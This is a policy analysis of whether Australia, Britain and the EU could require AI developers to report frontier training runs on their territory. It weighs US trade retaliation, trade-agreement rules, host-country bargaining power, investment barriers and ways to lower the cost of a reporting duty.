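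The US government would also have security reasons to object. Merchant points out that dangerous capabilities can emerge during training, so the United States has to trust a host country to protect the site and not to use its legal powers there against American interests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing two finished Anthropic models for 18 days. Officials willing to do that may not want a foreign agency to know when the next model's training starts, how much compute it will take and which building will hold its weights.

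### US retaliation against foreign technology rules

In August 2025, President Trump wrote that foreign digital taxes and market regulations "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" while sparing Chinese companies. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the statement in support of a broad trade investigation. Trump also threatened countries with such rules with higher tariffs and limits on exports of American chips.

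Trump's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices the US government finds "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory," as Superville and Binkley explain in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The administration has relied on it more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down many of his other tariffs.

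The threats have become more specific over time:

- In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the office named several European companies that had benefited from access to the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral.
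- In April 2026 Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he had possible Section 301 actions "in draft" and wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, Australia and South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026).
- In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).
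- On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets. Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026)). The next day Trump announced an investigation of the EU and predicted "a substantial TARIFF".

These disputes were about taxes, fines and competition rules, which cost companies a lot of money or force them to change their products. A confidential notice that a training run will start in March does neither. The US government might therefore tolerate it, especially since the Commerce Department proposed something similar for American companies in 2024.

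But even a threat can change a government's plans. The Korea Times reports that Greer took some credit for France's decision not to raise its digital services tax to 6%. A minister who wanted notice of training runs would have to persuade colleagues that the information was worth a possible tariff on wine or beef. In November 2026 the Trade Representative's office found against 14 economies under Section 301 in a dispute over manufacturing capacity (USTR 2026), so officials can't assume the administration is bluffing.

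### What trade agreements allow

Trade agreements leave considerable room for a reporting duty. The free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, in force since 2005, generally requires each country to treat the other's investors and service suppliers at least as favourably as its own. It also lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A rule that named American developers would be difficult to defend under this agreement, but one that covered anyone planning a training run above a certain size would be much easier. A company could still argue that Australia had chosen the size to spare its own firms.

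The agreement has no clause protecting source code, the instructions that programmers write, but some newer agreements do. The CPTPP, a trade pact that includes Australia and Britain but not the United States, prevents members from demanding source code as a condition for the sale or use of mass-market software. A notice that gives dates, chip numbers and expected operations contains no source code. Governments' legal position would be less certain if they demanded the training software or a copy of the weights, and lawyers could dispute whether weights count as source code.

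Neither Britain nor the EU has a comprehensive free trade agreement with the United States. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) describes how two earlier rounds of EU-US talks failed. In an August 2025 joint statement, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", which leaves room to disagree about which barriers are unjustified. South Korea went further and promised that American companies would not face discrimination in its digital services policy. American negotiators could ask Australia for the same promise.

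The US government could retaliate even against a rule that treated every company identically, because Section 301 covers "unreasonable" practices as well as discriminatory ones.

### The unfinished US-Australia technology deal

In October 2025 the two governments agreed to "develop and launch" a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). They were still negotiating it when Merchant wrote about it in August 2026, and neither appears to have announced a signing since. Australia could therefore still try to add a sentence recognising a host country's right to basic information about training on its territory.

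Britain's experience shows the risk of relying on such a deal. Merchant says that the US-UK version depended on progress in unrelated trade talks, which allowed the US government to suspend it as a punishment. She recommends that Australia insist on a standalone agreement that also exempts it from American export controls on frontier models. The exemption would be a much larger concession for the US than tolerating a reporting duty, and Australian negotiators who want both may have to prioritise one.

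On 15 November 2026 Australia signed a declaration with the United States, Britain and seven other countries under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reports that the members plan working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. That group could discuss a common form for reporting training runs, although the five areas of work that IANS lists do not include one.

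### Does hosting training give Australia bargaining power?

A country that hosts training may be able to negotiate for information that it would struggle to demand by law. Janet Egan, who co-wrote the know-your-customer proposal for cloud providers, makes this case in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, an interview with Walker (2026). She argues that hosting training gives a country more influence than hosting inference. A company can serve users from many small sites and move that work easily, but it prefers to train in a few very large clusters, probably in no more than two countries. Leaving is expensive once the company has helped build several gigawatts of power and computing in one place.

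Egan thinks Australia could ask developers for three kinds of access in return for hosting:

1. access to frontier models for Australians
2. a small share of the computing capacity for public research
3. information, through close work between the developers and the Australian AI Safety Institute.

The information could include incident reports, joint testing and details of models that developers use only internally. Egan considers these internal models the most capable and least safeguarded, and existing laws are most likely to miss them. She admits that she hasn't worked out the terms in detail, but contrasts her approach with writing excellent rules that nobody has to follow, because Australia is too small a market to influence developers the way the EU can.

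Walker, the interviewer, doubts that Australia could host enough compute to matter. If the world has 100 GW of AI computing by 2030 and half is in the United States, 20% to 30% of the world total would be around half of everything outside America. Australia currently has about 1.5 GW of data centres of all kinds. Egan replies that Australia needs to matter to particular companies, and that hosting half of one leading developer's training would be enough. They discuss an estimate that OpenAI might use about 6 GW for training in 2027. Half of that would be 3 GW, twice Australia's current total. Egan's target is ambitious but not absurd, since the planned Western Downs campus would provide 1.44 GW, nearly half of what is needed.

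Walker also warns that if Australia enforced a deal by cutting off a developer's computers, the US government could retaliate in another area, such as trade. Egan agrees, and compares such a cutoff to the Dutch government using its control over ASML's chipmaking machines, which she expects would start a trade war that the United States would probably win. She therefore favours "soft leverage", in which Australia becomes useful enough that developers argue for its interests in Washington. Merchant similarly calls it incoherent for a close ally to threaten to withhold its assets.

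This kind of influence could probably get Australia regular briefings. It is less suited to getting a reluctant developer to disclose a training run, because both Egan and Merchant advise against using the threat that would pressure the developer to comply.

A developer could also avoid disclosure without leaving Australia. A company with campuses in Texas and Queensland could do its most sensitive runs in Texas and use the Queensland chips to serve customers. Australia would keep the investment but wouldn't learn about those runs. A contract could require the developer to give notice of all its frontier runs, wherever they take place, but the developer would expect a lot in return.

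### What decides where companies build?

Other commentators think Australia has little bargaining power. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* (2026) warns that if Australia blocks data centres, companies will build them in countries with less interest in safety. It concludes that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia." The law firm Mallesons also expects capacity to move to places like Singapore if Australia doesn't settle its copyright rules.

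Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* identifies five barriers to investment: power, water, planning approvals, the timing of foreign investment review, and copyright. Together with Egan's and Merchant's accounts, it gives a fair picture of what companies care about.

| Factor | Why it matters | Australia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Connecting to the grid in Virginia takes four to seven years | Plenty of land and sun, but speculative projects clog the connection queues |
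| Approvals | Investors want predictable decisions as well as fast ones | Victoria approved a A$1 billion project in 75 days; Queensland has suspended its decision on Western Downs |
| Copyright | Developers want to train without buying licences for public data | No broad exemption, unlike Japan and Singapore |
| Chips | A site is useless without accelerators, which are scarce | Dependent on American designs, but a close ally |

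Copyright may matter most for training. American developers argue in court that training on published work is "fair use", which needs no licence. The legal test partly considers whether their use harms a market for licences. If they bought licences in Australia, opponents could cite the purchases as evidence that such a market exists. Egan therefore calls copyright a red line and says developers would rather pay into a fund for artists. Walker mentions a more cynical view that very rich companies could afford licences and are exaggerating the problem. Neither knows of a study that has worked out the cost.

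Mallesons doesn't list reporting duties as a barrier. This is only weak evidence that investors would accept a duty to report training runs, because Australia had no such duty. But the firm suggests private briefings between investors and the Foreign Investment Review Board about the customers of a planned data centre. Investors who want to discuss their customers with officials in advance are unlikely to abandon a project because they have to name those customers on a form.

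Anthropic's decisions also suggest that companies will tolerate some regulation. According to Merchant, the Australian government announced mandatory AI standards in July 2026. Anthropic signed lease papers for Western Downs in September, before it could know exactly what the standards would require. The government announced its plans for frontier developers only in November, so it's too early to say how they will affect investment.

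The cost of a reporting duty would depend mostly on whether the developer had to delay training. Filling in a form might take a few employees a few days. But suppose a law prohibited a run until 30 days after the notice, and the developer had reserved 100 MW of Colossus 2's equipment. That much equipment is equivalent to about 117,500 H100s, which would cost about $6.3 million a day at $2.25 per chip-hour. If the chips stood idle for all 30 days, the delay would cost about $190 million. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but it might still decide to train elsewhere. A government that only wants early notice should let the run begin on schedule.

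### Ways to lower the cost

The duty should apply equally to domestic, American and Chinese developers, including their subsidiaries. Covering Chinese companies matters diplomatically because Trump has complained that foreign rules spare them. It would also give the US government information it wants about who is renting American chips abroad.

Officials can leave out questions about a model's design, training data and source code, and keep the answers they receive confidential.

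**Governments should reward trusted investors carefully.** A trusted-investor route gives companies with a good record faster approval or fewer filings. A British parliamentary committee wanted a fast track for accredited investors from allied countries, but the government refused. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026) reports the government's reasons, which are that officials already clear most notifications quickly and that the risk can come from the business being bought or the degree of control, not only from the buyer. Paul, Weiss thinks the government is overlooking the burden on investors.

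The government's second reason applies especially to AI, because a model that can help with cyber attacks is a concern even if the company training it comes from a friendly country. A fast track that exempted American investors would therefore remove the most important developers from view. Britain or Australia could instead offer faster approval to investors that agree to give notice of every large training run, so that officials keep receiving information after the deal closes.

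**Governments could negotiate with developers directly.** Australia has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on safety collaboration, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Either government could ask to add notice of training runs. This would be quick and unlikely to provoke a trade dispute, since the companies would have agreed to it. According to the Lowy Institute's *Australia's AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, developers accepted independent evaluation and oversight in the White House accord on AI safety. That would also make the request easier. But an agreement covers only the companies that sign it, and a developer that wants to hide its plans has good reason not to sign.

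A developer that trains in Australia and sells in Europe could send one report to one agency, which would share it with the other governments entitled to see it. The Five Eyes countries already have secure ways to exchange such information, and the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI in June 2026, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The allies would need to agree on one form, one way of counting operations and limits on how each government could use the answers.

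The biggest difficulty is American participation. If developers filed with CAISI, the American AI testing centre, the US government would have less reason to fear that allies were collecting secrets about its industry. But American law doesn't require those filings, and a future administration could stop sharing them. Australia, Britain and the EU could start without the United States, but the information they shared would be almost entirely about American companies, and American officials might see the arrangement as a coalition against them. It would be safer to invite CAISI from the beginning and let each host country keep its own power to demand the information if sharing stopped.

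### What the host would have to offer

Developers have the most to gain from faster access to power and a single office that guides them through approvals. Australia could also offer legal certainty about copyright. Walker and Egan discuss a proposal from Good Ancestors for a permit to train in Australia, combined with a separate fund for creative workers and government help with approvals. A permit like this would suit a reporting duty because it would apply to training itself rather than to the purchase of a building. The government could renew the permit each year only if the developer reported its training runs.

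Britain can't easily compete on land or electricity, but it can offer expertise. Merchant puts the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at £66 million, compared with A$7.5 million for the Australian institute. If a developer gave Britain early notice, the institute could have experienced testers ready to start when training ended. The EU has less need to offer anything, because the AI Act's duty applies wherever a developer trains. But it has to decide how much American retaliation it will accept to enforce that duty.

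The US government would probably find help with security the most attractive offer. A host country could help protect model weights from foreign spies, warn developers about specific threats, and share what it learned about Chinese companies using American chips. iTnews' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* reported in August 2026 that the administration planned to press its Pax Silica partners to choose between the United States and China. Australia and Britain could present a request for notice of training runs as part of protecting American technology on their soil. But if they later used the notices to delay a run or fine the developer for something unrelated, American officials would have good reason to object to the next request.
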